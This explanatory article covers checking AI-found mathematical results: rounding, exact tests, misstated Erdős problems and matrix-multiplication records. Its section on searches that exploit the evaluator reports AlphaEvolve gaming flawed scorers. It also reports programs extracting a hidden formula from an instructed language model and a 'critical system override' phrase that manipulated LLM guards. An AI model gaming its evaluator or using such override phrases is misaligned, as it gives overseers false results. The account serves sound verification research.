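AlphaEvolve's improvement on Erdős's minimum overlap problem is much smaller. In this problem, the whole numbers from 1 to 2n are split into two sets A and B of n numbers each. For every k, one counts the pairs with a in A, b in B and a − b = k. Erdős asked how small the largest of these counts can be. For large n, this minimum is about n times a constant. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound on that constant from 0.380926 (0.38092685 with more digits) to 0.380924, a gain of about 0.0000029.

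The object behind the bound is a step function h on the interval from 0 to 2. Its values are between 0 and 1, and the area under it is exactly 1. It describes what share of the numbers in each region goes into A. The bound is the largest value, over all shifts k, of

∫ h(x)(1 − h(x + k)) dx,

where both x and x + k stay in the interval.

A finite test covers all of the infinitely many shifts. If h has N steps of equal width and heights h₁, …, h_N, the integral for a shift of m whole steps is (2/N) Σ hᵢ(1 − hᵢ₊ₘ). Between two neighboring whole-step shifts, the integral changes linearly, so it never exceeds the larger of its values at those two shifts. The test therefore needs only 2N − 1 shifts, and it is exact when the heights are given as fractions.

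The area condition also requires the heights to add up to exactly N/2, and rounding usually changes the sum. Dividing every height by the total restores the area but can raise a height of 1 above the allowed maximum. It is safer to round some heights up and others down until the sum is right. If every height then differs from its original value by at most e, the integral changes by at most 2e + 2e². With five decimals, this error could be 0.00002, or seven times the gain.

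| | 26 circles | Minimum overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the old record | At least 0.0008 | About 0.0000029 |
| Largest loss with five decimals | 0.00044 | 0.00002 |
| Largest loss with six decimals | 0.000044 | 0.000002 |
| Largest loss with seven decimals | 0.0000044 | 0.0000002 |

These are worst-case losses, and the actual ones may be much smaller. For the overlap problem, six decimals are just enough to guarantee an improvement, and seven leave a comfortable margin.

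### Interval arithmetic

Some objects have coordinates that fractions cannot express exactly. The coordinates of a regular hexagon's corners involve √3, and rotating the hexagon introduces sines and cosines. Interval arithmetic replaces each such number with a lower and an upper limit. Every calculation rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the true result lies between them.

In the two-circle example, the exact distance between the centres is 2 − √2. Since √2 is between 1.4142 and 1.4143, the distance is between 0.5857 and 0.5858. If the radii add up to 0.5856, this proves that the circles do not overlap. If they add up to 0.58578, the test is inconclusive, and the tester needs more digits of √2. Taking √2 between 1.414213 and 1.414214 puts the distance above 0.585786, which proves that these circles do not overlap either.

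If two circles touch exactly, more digits never help to show that they don't overlap, because the interval for the gap between them always contains zero. Interval arithmetic therefore works well with a safety margin, which turns contacts into small gaps.

Georgiev and colleagues used a similar principle for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns. They divided the solid into small cells, moved it in very small steps and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole way. This gave a rigorous lower bound of 1.81 on the volume, while their estimate was 1.84. An announcement that gives only the estimate would overstate what the calculation proved.

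Shrinking doesn't help when an object has to satisfy equations exactly. A spherical t-design is a set of points on a sphere such that every polynomial of degree up to t has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. Moving the points slightly usually breaks this equality, so there is no margin for rounding error. Georgiev and colleagues accepted sets of points whose total error was below 10⁻⁸, including one of 198 points for t = 19. They describe these as high-precision candidates and leave the proof to future work.

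Such a proof would show that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. With one unknown, this can be easy. For example, x² = 2 has a solution between 1.41 and 1.42 because 1.41² is less than 2 and 1.42² is more than 2. With many unknowns, a program can draw a small box around the candidate and choose a continuous map whose fixed points, the points it doesn't move, all solve the equations. It then uses interval arithmetic to show that the map sends the whole box into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map has a fixed point in the box, and that point is an exact solution. Georgiev and colleagues suggest a fixed-point method of this kind with Arb and FLINT, two software libraries that have since merged.

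Interpreting a reported error also requires knowing its formula. For seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 that all touch one another, AlphaEvolve reached an error of about 10⁻²³. This error is a sum of squares, so a single pair of cylinders could still be off by about 3 × 10⁻¹². That is small enough to attempt a proof, and other researchers had already proved that such an arrangement exists. With eight cylinders, the error never fell below 0.003.

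### The kissing configuration in dimension 11

AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres around a central one is easier to check than the circle packing, because Novikov and colleagues give its coordinates as integers. It is a list of 593 points in 11 dimensions, none at the origin. The smallest distance between two points is at least as large as the largest distance from a point to the origin.

This condition guarantees that the directions to any two points x and y are at least 60 degrees apart. In the triangle formed by x, y and the centre, the side from x to y is at least as long as the other two. The angle opposite the longest side is the largest, and the largest angle of a triangle is at least 60 degrees. The same follows from dot products, without a picture:

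1. By assumption, |x − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y is at least as large as both |x|² and |y|².
2. So 2x·y is at most the smaller of |x|² and |y|², which is at most |x||y|.
3. The cosine of the angle is x·y / (|x||y|), so it is at most 1/2, and the angle is at least 60 degrees.

We can place a sphere of radius 1 in the direction of each point, with its centre at distance 2 from the origin. Each of these spheres touches the central sphere of radius 1. The lines from the origin to any two of their centres have length 2 and meet at 60 degrees or more, so the centres are at least 2 apart and the spheres do not overlap.

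Squaring the distances leaves only integers, and 593 points have 593 × 592 / 2 = 175,528 pairs:

```python
P = [tuple(map(int, line.split())) for line in open("points.txt")]
assert len(P) == 593 and all(len(p) == 11 for p in P)
assert all(any(p) for p in P)
M = max(sum(a*a for a in p) for p in P)
for i, p in enumerate(P):
    for q in P[i+1:]:
        assert sum((a - b)**2 for a, b in zip(p, q)) >= M
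```

The third line rejects the origin. Without this check, if 592 valid points were all equally far from the origin, adding the origin to the list would pass every distance test, and the list would appear to contain 593 spheres. Repeated points need no separate check because the distance between them is zero, which fails the distance test. Python's integers can be as large as necessary, but 64-bit integers in many other languages overflow above about 9 × 10¹⁸, and the squares of ten-digit coordinates can exceed that.

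A tester can first try the program on a small case by changing the two sizes. One such case is the 12 points in three dimensions with one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1. Each point has squared length 2. The squared distance between any two is a positive even number, so it is at least 2 and all 66 pairs pass. This gives the familiar arrangement of 12 spheres around a central one.

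Georgiev and colleagues used decimals in the search. They placed the spheres at distance 2 from the centre and added a penalty of 2 − d for every pair whose centres were a distance d < 2 apart. A total penalty below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. In general, one can multiply all the coordinates by a large number and round them to integers. Rounding slightly changes the points' distances from the centre, but the condition above allows unequal distances.

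Rounding to integers works only if the arrangement stays valid when its points move slightly. In the plane, six circles fit around an equal one only with neighbouring centres exactly 60 degrees apart, as seen from the central circle's centre. Two directions with integer coordinates can never be exactly 60 degrees apart in the plane, because the tangent of 60 degrees is √3, which is irrational. So no list of six integer points can pass the test, although the arrangement exists.

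### Searches that exploit the evaluator

Tolerances are riskier when a program searches for high scores, because it may find the objects that the evaluator scores wrongly. Terence Tao, a researcher on the 67-problem study, writes in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their verification code. These included degenerate solutions and approximate solutions that the code scored too high.

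This happened on the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried. The goal was to find a function whose overlap with shifted copies of itself stayed large compared with the square of its total area. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always produced highly irregular functions that the numerical integration handled badly, and these received impossibly high scores. The researchers would allow only bounded step functions with fixed step widths if they tried the problem again, a setup that improved the earlier bounds on several similar problems.

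In another experiment, the evaluator's calculation would have been wrong even without rounding. The question was how few triangles a network can have if a given share of its possible connections is present. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, and the evaluator plotted each one's share of triangles against its share of connections. It joined the points with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area under them. But the true minimum curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two achievable points can pass below it, where no network exists. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and it scored better than the proven optimum.

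The researchers replaced the straight lines with limits that follow from a theorem. If a network has connection share p and triangle share t, the minimum triangle share is at most t for any smaller connection share and at most t + 3(q − p) for any larger connection share q. The new score used the area under these combined limits, and the search then converged to the correct curve.

The researchers noticed this error because they already knew the best possible score. On an open problem, a similar error might go unnoticed. A false sum of 2.6358 for 26 circles, for example, would have looked as plausible as a real one.

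Language models make especially weak evaluators. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model that had been given the function. The model had instructions not to reveal it, but some questions made the model repeat the formula, and the best programs got it to do this quickly. The researchers then limited the answers to "yes" and "no", counting anything else as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the model still answered many of the harder questions wrongly.

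In a logic puzzle with a top prize of $110, cheap language models played three guards who lied or told the truth according to fixed rules. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that guarantees the top prize, but the strategy earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood the complicated questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. The program that finally earned $110 every time manipulated the models instead of solving the puzzle. It told the guards that a "critical system override" required them to tell the truth.

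For several other problems, Georgiev and colleagues built in protection against errors of this kind:

| Problem | Possible loophole | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| A convex polygon where every corner has four others at equal distances | Moving corners very close together or far apart | Fix the polygon's diameter at 1 and divide the error by the square of the shortest side |
| Cylinders that all touch one another | Nearly parallel cylinders, which exploit numerical inaccuracy | Require every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100 |
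| Points and lines with as many points on lines as possible | Counting a point that only nearly lies on a line | Use integer points and lines with rational slopes and intercepts |
| Many points with no convex polygon of a given size | Points that nearly coincide or nearly lie on a line | Reject points that are too close and triangles that are too small |

Restricting a search to integer points can also exclude good objects, because some arrangements of points and lines cannot exist on an integer grid.

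Making the evaluator strict can also slow the search. If every imperfect arrangement of cylinders scores minus infinity, the scores don't distinguish nearly correct arrangements from bad ones. Georgiev and colleagues had more success with a score that changed gradually with the distances. Such a loose score does no harm if the final object must then pass a separate exact test.

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues protect the 20-digit test for formulas by showing the AI system at most five digits of the constant. A formula fitted only to those five digits is very unlikely to match the rest. A system could instead submit a program that calculates the constant numerically without finding a formula, so a compliance checker looks for numerical integration, root-finding and constants typed in as decimals. However, the checker is a language model, and a search can get around one, as the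 guessing game showed.

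## Checking that the problem solved is the one that was asked

Exact checks and proof checkers test a stated property. If the statement differs from what the question's author meant, a correct answer can still fail to solve the intended problem.

Sometimes an author or a copyist gets the statement wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a library of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean, gives an example about colouring infinite graphs. In 1968 Erdős and András Hajnal asked for a graph in which every subgraph of a certain size needs at most a countably infinite number of colours. Erdős left out "at most" in a 1969 paper, which made the answer trivial, because a subgraph with no connections needs only one colour.

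Other problems use a term with several meanings, such as "density" in Erdős problem 741. The density of a set is the share of the whole numbers that belong to it. If this share never settles on a limit as one counts further, the set has no exact density, but it still has an upper and a lower density, the highest and lowest values the share keeps coming back to. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI system disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density is still open.

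A trivial case can also slip in. As originally worded, Erdős problem 728 asks whether, for given constants ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n such that

- a and b are both greater than εn,
- a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, and
- a + b is greater than n + C log n.

If ε is less than 1, we can simply take a = b = n. Both products are then n!·n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n for large n.

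A formal statement can differ from the informal one. A definition in the Formal Conjectures library was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required an odd coefficient for every power of x. In Lean, powers above a polynomial's degree have coefficient 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition.

### An audit of 700 problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often correct answers solve a different problem from the one asked. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems then listed as open on Thomas Bloom's Erdős Problems website. Aletheia writes its solutions in ordinary prose and has its own AI verifier, which rejected most of them. Mathematicians reviewed the rest. Most of these reviewers were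 not experts in the relevant fields, so they first narrowed the solutions quickly to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined closely.

| Result | Number | Share of graded responses |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | |
| Responses the AI verifier considered potentially correct | 212 | |
| Too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 | |
| Graded by people | 200 | 100% |
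| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Technically correct, but missed the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Technically correct, and answered the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Someone who checked only for correctness would have counted 63 successes instead of 13. The true success rate may be higher than 13 out of 700, because nobody graded the 488 responses that the AI verifier had rejected.

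Most of the misreadings came from notation and definitions. Bloom's website explains its conventions, but Aletheia had not received them, so it often chose a valid meaning of a term other than the intended one. For example, "convolution" can mean additive convolution, which combines terms whose positions add up to n, or Dirichlet convolution, which combines terms whose positions multiply to n. If both sequences start at position 1 and every term is 1, the sixth term is 5 under additive convolution (1+5, 2+4, 3+3, 4+2, 5+1) and 4 under Dirichlet convolution (1×6, 2×3, 3×2, 6×1). Many of the 50 misses may therefore reflect missing instructions as much as weak mathematics. In other cases, the website or Erdős's papers contained a subtle error that made the problem too easy.

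Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 remaining answers as follows:

| Outcome | Erdős problems |
|---|---|
| Seemingly new solution | 652, 1051 |
| Seemingly new solution to one part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Correct solution that people later found in the literature | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Aletheia itself pointed to a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

That makes four seemingly new results and nine that were already in the literature.

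The wording matters even among the four. Problem 654 asks whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, one must have close to n different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample with all the points on the x-axis and y-axis, in mirror-image pairs. A point on one axis is equally far from both members of each pair on the other axis, so it has fewer than 3n/4 different distances. But Erdős had elsewhere asked the question with the extra condition that no three points are on a line, which rules out this counterexample. The mathematicians therefore counted the answer as partial, although it fully answered the question as worded on the website.

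People can also disagree about whether a proof is correct. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first proof for problem 1051, which asks whether certain infinite sums are irrational. Aletheia justified one important step only by writing that "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply" the result. Four graders accepted this as standard, but the fifth thought it was not rigorous enough and marked the proof incorrect. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the paper uses a proof from another run. Kevin Barreto, a mathematician on the project, has since formalised the solution in Lean. A proof checker can settle this kind of dispute, but it could not have corrected the 50 answers to the wrong questions.

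### Erdős problem 75

Problem 75 shows how hard it can be to notice that a problem is misstated. It concerns infinite graphs, which are infinite sets of vertices with connections between some pairs. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that connected vertices have different colours. An independent set is a set of vertices with no connections among them. ℵ₁ is the smallest infinity larger than the number of whole numbers.

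The version on the website asked for a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ such that, for every ε > 0, any n of its vertices contain an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) vertices once n is large enough.

Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. For any function f, the theorem provides a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which every part that needs k ≥ 3 colours has at least f(k − 3) vertices. Aletheia chose f(x) = 2^(2^x), and the rest of the proof is short:

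1. If a part with n vertices needs k colours, then n is at least 2^(2^(k−3)), so k is at most log₂ log₂ n + 3.
2. Vertices of the same colour are not connected, so the most common colour gives an independent set of at least n/k vertices.
3. The double logarithm grows so slowly that n/k is greater than n^(1−ε) for large n.

The proof is correct, and Bloom had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. But outside experts told Feng and colleagues that the printed question left out the condition that the graph has only ℵ₁ vertices. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper with Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, and again in another 1995 paper.

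An answer from another Google model to a stronger version of the problem shows that the missing condition matters. The answer uses a graph with a vertex for every pair (x, y) with x < y from a huge ordered set, and an edge between (x, y) and (y, z). After the mathematicians added the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets, the proof showed that this graph has chromatic number ℵ₁ and that any n of its vertices contain an independent set of at least n/4. But the graph has more than ℵ₁ vertices, and keeping only ℵ₁ of them does not help.

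Any ℵ₁ of the vertices involve at most ℵ₁ elements x, y and so on. Under the continuum hypothesis, each element can have its own infinite sequence of 0s and 1s as a label. We can then colour each vertex (x, y) by the first position where the labels of x and y differ, together with x's digit there. If (x, y) and (y, z) had the same colour, x and y would have the same digit at a position where their labels differ, which is impossible. This colouring uses only countably many colours, so every part of the graph with ℵ₁ vertices has too small a chromatic number for the intended problem.

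### A proof checker accepts the easier version

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs. Aristotle produced a proof within hours, and Lean accepted it.

The bases in this problem are whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all different and at least 3, such that 1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) is at least 1. One example is 3, 4 and 7, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once. The problem's difficulty depends on whether d⁰ = 1 counts as a power.

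If 1 counts as a power of each base, a known result called Brown's criterion gives the answer. Suppose a list of whole numbers in increasing order starts with 1, and no term is more than 1 larger than the sum of all earlier terms. Then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list, each used at most once. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the list is 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. In general, if the next term is N, the earlier powers of a base d add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). If the values of 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, as they do for 3, 4 and 7, then all the earlier terms add up to at least N − 1, so the list meets the criterion.

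If 1 does not count, the list of powers of 3, 4 and 7 starts with 3, and this argument no longer applies. For example, 5 and 6 are not sums of this kind, so the question is whether every large enough number is. The bases must also have no common factor, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor.

In Nguyễn's discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom explains that Erdős asked both versions. The harder one is in a 1996 paper he wrote with three co-authors, and the easier one, which Aristotle solved, is in two little-known problem collections from 1997. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős left out a key hypothesis. Bloom also says Erdős may have miswritten the problem, but calls this speculation. Either way, an accurate announcement would have said that the AI system solved the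 easier of two versions.

According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement initially had a separate error, an extra hypothesis that nobody had intended. An extra hypothesis can make a theorem weaker, but Aristotle's proof happened not to use it. The formal result therefore settled the question on the website, though not the one in the 1996 paper.

### How to check the intended problem

The original source is worth checking because a catalogue entry may already be an interpretation. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly and that Bloom worked out the most sensible version for his Erdős Problems website. One source may not be enough, since the paper behind problem 75 itself contained an error. It helps to compare every paper in which the author posed the question and to read the definitions that the catalogue uses.

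One check is to try small and degenerate cases, such as setting variables to 0 or 1, making two of them equal, or putting all the points on a line. If such a case settles a supposedly hard problem, the statement is probably missing a condition. For example, a problem on Ben Green's list of open problems involves two sets A and B of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 elements. The question is whether some sum of an element of A and an element of B must be composite. For N = 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the literal answer is no. But Green was asking about sufficiently large N.

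**A suspiciously short answer is a reason to reread the problem.** Within an hour of the first post in Nguyễn's thread, Kevin Buzzard remarked on the length of the problem 124 proof and asked for someone to confirm the statement. James Hanson objected to part of his reasoning, pointing out that nobody can rule out a three-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Shortness is therefore not evidence that an answer is wrong. A long proof can also answer a misstated question, as the proof for the stronger version of problem 75 did, even though it needed three lemmas and a theorem about infinite sets.

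**It helps to ask a specialist and agree on the exact wording**, as Problem 728 illustrates. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, recounts that Barreto announced a Lean proof on 4 January 2026, which Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. Participants in the website's forum pointed out that the problem was vague, agreed to treat the proof as a partial result, and identified the version they considered the real problem. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and by 6 January Aristotle had a formal proof.

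Under the new theorem, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2, there are infinitely many examples where a and b are between εn and (1 − ε)n, and a + b − n is between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The upper limit on a and b excludes the trivial case a = b = n.

Ideally, specialists would agree on the problem's exact wording before they see a solution, so that they are not tempted to choose the reading it solves. If whoever posed the problem is alive, a tester can ask what they meant. Erdős died in 1996, so for some of his problems a tester can only say which version a proof settles.

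### Why a proof checker cannot do this step

A proof checker works only with the formal statement. To compare that statement with the author's intention, it would need a formal version of the intention, and somebody would have to check that version too.

Adamczewski and Bloom use a tool called Comparator to confirm that a proof's statement, and every definition it depends on, is identical to a trusted copy. Somebody still has to check that the trusted copy is correct, so Bloom reviewed every statement that their automated pipeline translated into Lean.

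Writing a faithful statement is difficult partly because Lean has its own conventions. Its natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction stops there, so 3 − 5 is 0. Division rounds down, so ½ × 2 is 0 in the natural numbers but 1 in the fractions. *Formal Conjectures* sorts 291 errors that contributors have fixed in the library:

| Source of the error | Number |
|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the informal text, for example by leaving out a condition | 140 |
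| Misunderstanding how Lean represents numbers and other objects | 103 |
| A convention that the informal text took for granted | 23 |
| A change that crept in as people repeated the problem | 15 |
| Lean syntax, such as misplaced brackets | 9 |
| A mathematical mistake in the informal source | 1 |

About 87% of these errors came from the translation into Lean. The true share may be lower, because errors in the source are harder to notice than translation errors, which a Lean expert can spot without knowing the field.

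### What reviewed libraries add

In a reviewed library, people can write and check a statement before anyone has a solution to defend. A formal proof confirmed Alpöge's July 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture against a statement that was already in the Formal Conjectures library. A claimed solution to the Hopf problem, about whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, passed the same kind of test.

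The library also includes 2,144 small test statements. For instance, a definition of polynomials with only odd coefficients could be tested by proving that 1 + x is one of them. The faulty definition above would have failed that test. The maintainers regularly run AI provers on the statements, trying both to prove and to disprove them. When they inspect the results, they mostly find errors in the statements.

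Reviewed statements still contain mistakes. An audit of 100 statements from the library, none tagged as open problems, found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had a slightly different meaning but were at least as difficult, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. Weaker statements are the most dangerous here because a correct proof of one can look like a solution to the full problem.

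*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives similar evidence for theorems from a leading journal. After people had formalised and reviewed statements from 50 papers, AI audits found formalisation mistakes for 11 of them. For another 7, the audits found that the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. By contrast, *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that a human reviewer checked all 44 conjectures that another AI system had resolved and found no errors of this kind. The risk seems to vary considerably between collections.

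AI systems can help with the review. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes back-translation, in which one model turns the Lean statement into literal English, with instructions to preserve any errors, and another lists the differences between the translation and the original problem. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents review each of 200 statements twice, once against the source and once for problems with Lean's conventions. Because a research problem that Lean's standard automation can solve at once is probably misstated, they also ran that automation on every statement, and it solved none of them.

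These methods can miss errors, so whenever someone resolves an open conjecture in the Formal Conjectures library, the maintainers inspect its statement again by hand.

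## Comparing the object with the best known result

An object that works and answers the intended question may still be no better than what people already had. Whether it beats the best known result depends on the record, date and setting used for the comparison, and announcements often leave out at least one of these. For example, using 48 multiplications to multiply 4×4 matrices was a record in one setting in 2025, but a method that needs only 46 in another setting had been known since 1970.

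A tester can pin down the claim in five steps:

1. Write down the setting: what the number counts, which coefficients the object may use, what the method assumes about its inputs, and whether approximate objects qualify.
2. Find the table or catalogue that specialists use for that setting, then look for newer papers that cite its entry.
3. Note when the keeper last updated the record and when the new object appeared.
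4. Recompute the old value from its own data, in the same units and with more digits than the claimed gain.
5. Try to reach the new value by combining older results.

Recomputing the old value can change the size of an improvement. For one constant in Fourier analysis, an earlier paper reported an upper bound of 0.353. Novikov and colleagues recomputed it from that paper's solution and got 0.3523, so their own bound of 0.3521 was an improvement of 0.0002 instead of 0.0009. The old and new values must also measure the same quantity. For 16 points in the plane, the catalogue they used lists 12.890, which is the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest distances. The ratio itself is about 3.59.

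### The settings of the 4×4 record

Strassen's method takes 49 multiplications in every setting. Its only coefficients are 0, 1 and −1, so it works when the entries are fractions, complex numbers, integers modulo 2 or themselves matrices.

The scheme with 47 multiplications, which Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2022, works only in arithmetic modulo 2.

For a single pair of matrices of ordinary numbers, 48 is older than Strassen's method. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd used the identity

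x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Each entry of a 4×4 product is a sum of four products, so computing it uses the identity twice. The 16 entries therefore take 32 multiplications of the form (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁). The products x₁x₂ depend only on a row of the first matrix, so two per row are enough, or 8 in all. The products y₁y₂ depend only on a column of the second matrix and add another 8, for a total of 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman lowered the number to 46 for number systems that allow division by 2, and Andreas Rosowski later removed that condition.

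These methods work only if the entries commute, that is, if xy always equals yx. Multiplying out the right-hand side of Winograd's identity gives y₂x₂ where the left-hand side has x₂y₂. The two are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices. For example, let x₁ and y₁ be zero and let

x₂ = [0 1; 0 0] and y₂ = [0 0; 1 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The correct answer is x₂y₂ = [1 0; 0 0], but the identity gives y₂x₂ = [0 0; 0 1]. Someone who splits a large matrix into blocks can therefore use Winograd's or Waksman's method only at the last level, where the entries are numbers.

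AlphaEvolve's 48 was thus a record only for schemes that work on blocks and may use complex numbers.

### An earlier scheme with 48 multiplications

Even in this setting, the comparison with 49 left out an earlier result. In *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations*, Kaporin (2024) had announced a scheme with 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices and one with 32 for multiplying a 2×4 matrix by a 4×5 matrix. Novikov and colleagues list 49 and 33 as the best known results for these sizes.

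Kaporin solved the Brent equations numerically. *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* cites a check of the 4×4 scheme whose title includes the phrase "exact up to the floating point tolerance". As with packings given in decimals, such a check does not show whether an exact scheme exists nearby. Kaporin's scheme came first if the record includes numerical schemes, but AlphaEvolve's may still be the first with 48 multiplications if only schemes with exact coefficients count.

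AlphaEvolve's scheme differs from Kaporin's by more than a change of coordinates. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) proves that no change of coordinates removes the complex numbers from Kaporin's scheme. Such a change does remove them from AlphaEvolve's scheme.

### The cost of complex numbers

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, objected that the number 48 means little for real matrices, which are common in applications. AlphaEvolve's scheme can require complex multiplications even when both matrices are real, and each complex multiplication takes three real ones. To multiply p + qi by r + si, one computes pr, qs and (p + q)(r + s). The real part of the result is pr − qs, and the imaginary part is (p + q)(r + s) − pr − qs.

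If k of the 48 multiplications are complex, the scheme needs 48 + 2k real multiplications, which is between 50 and 144. One complex multiplication would make it worse than Strassen's 49, and nine would make it worse than the schoolbook method's 64. The objection doesn't affect how the work grows with matrix size, because complex arithmetic at most triples the number of multiplications at any size.

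Later in June 2025, Dumas and colleagues removed the problem by publishing their equivalent scheme with only rational coefficients. When the input matrices are real, every intermediate value is also real, so the scheme takes 48 real multiplications, not counting multiplications by fixed fractions such as ½. It works in any number system that contains a half. This includes arithmetic modulo 3, where −1 has no square root but 2 acts as a half because 2 × 2 = 1.

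AlphaEvolve's scheme does not work modulo 2, and no change of coordinates gives it integer coefficients. Moran and colleagues proved this using traces, which are sums of the diagonal entries of a matrix. They multiplied the coefficient matrices of two terms and took the trace of the product. A change of coordinates does not alter this trace, and the trace would be an integer for any scheme with integer coefficients. For some pairs of terms in AlphaEvolve's scheme, the trace is ½.

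| Setting | Multiplications | Method | Works on blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number system | 49 | Strassen, 1969 | Yes |
| Arithmetic modulo 2 | 47 | Fawzi and colleagues, 2022 | Yes |
| Entries that commute | 46 | Waksman, 1970, and later Rosowski | No |
| Complex numbers | 48 | AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Yes |
| Any number system with a half | 48 | Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | Yes |

### Growth exponents and other measures

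A 4×4 scheme with r multiplications reduces the product of two n×n matrices to r products of matrices a quarter as wide. If n = 4ᵏ, applying the scheme recursively takes rᵏ multiplications, which equals n to the power log₄ r. As mentioned earlier, this exponent is about 2.807 for 49 multiplications and 2.792 for 48.

For two 1,024×1,024 matrices (k = 5), the schoolbook method takes 1,073,741,824 multiplications and Strassen's method takes 49⁵ = 282,475,249. The newer scheme takes 48⁵ = 254,803,968, about 10% fewer than Strassen's.

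AlphaEvolve's scheme never held the record for the exponent. Dario Bini and colleagues had already reached 2.7799 in 1979. In February 2026, Moran and colleagues gave 2.371339 as the best bound, and the bound of 9/4 in OpenAI's 2026 listing is lower. According to Moran and colleagues, many of the improvements to the exponent are relevant only for astronomically large matrices. This is why researchers also look for better schemes for small matrices.

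Schemes with the same number of multiplications can differ in total operations and in rounding error. Counting additions, multiplying n×n matrices with a 48-multiplication scheme takes roughly a constant times n to the power 2.792 operations. The constant is about 10.8 for the rational scheme as Dumas and colleagues implemented it. The catalogue entry *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* lists a 2026 variant with a constant of 7.375. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gives another variant, which has smaller rounding errors but needs somewhat more operations. Someone could therefore announce a new record for 4×4 matrices without reducing the number of multiplications.

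### AlphaEvolve's table of 54 sizes

The 4×4 case is one of 54 matrix sizes in the white paper by Novikov and colleagues. They write ⟨m,n,p⟩ for multiplying an m×n matrix by an n×p matrix. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 sizes, beat it for 14 and fell short for 2. These are the 14 improvements, with the new number of multiplications after each size:

| Multiplications saved | Sizes |
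|---|---|
| 1 | ⟨2,4,5⟩ 32, ⟨2,4,7⟩ 45, ⟨2,4,8⟩ 51, ⟨2,5,6⟩ 47, ⟨3,4,8⟩ 74, ⟨4,4,4⟩ 48, ⟨4,4,5⟩ 61 |
| 2 | ⟨3,4,6⟩ 54, ⟨3,5,6⟩ 68, ⟨3,5,7⟩ 80, ⟨4,4,7⟩ 85, ⟨4,4,8⟩ 96 |
| 3 | ⟨3,4,7⟩ 63, ⟨4,5,6⟩ 90 |

The 14 improvements are not independent. A 4×8 matrix consists of two 4×4 blocks, so using a 48-multiplication scheme for ⟨4,4,4⟩ twice gives a scheme for ⟨4,4,8⟩ with 2 × 48 = 96 multiplications. The old record of 98 was 2 × 49. The old record of 87 for ⟨4,4,7⟩ was 49 for a 4×4 block plus 38 for a 4×3 block. Replacing 49 with 48 gives 86, so only the reduction from 86 to the new record of 85 needed a further discovery.

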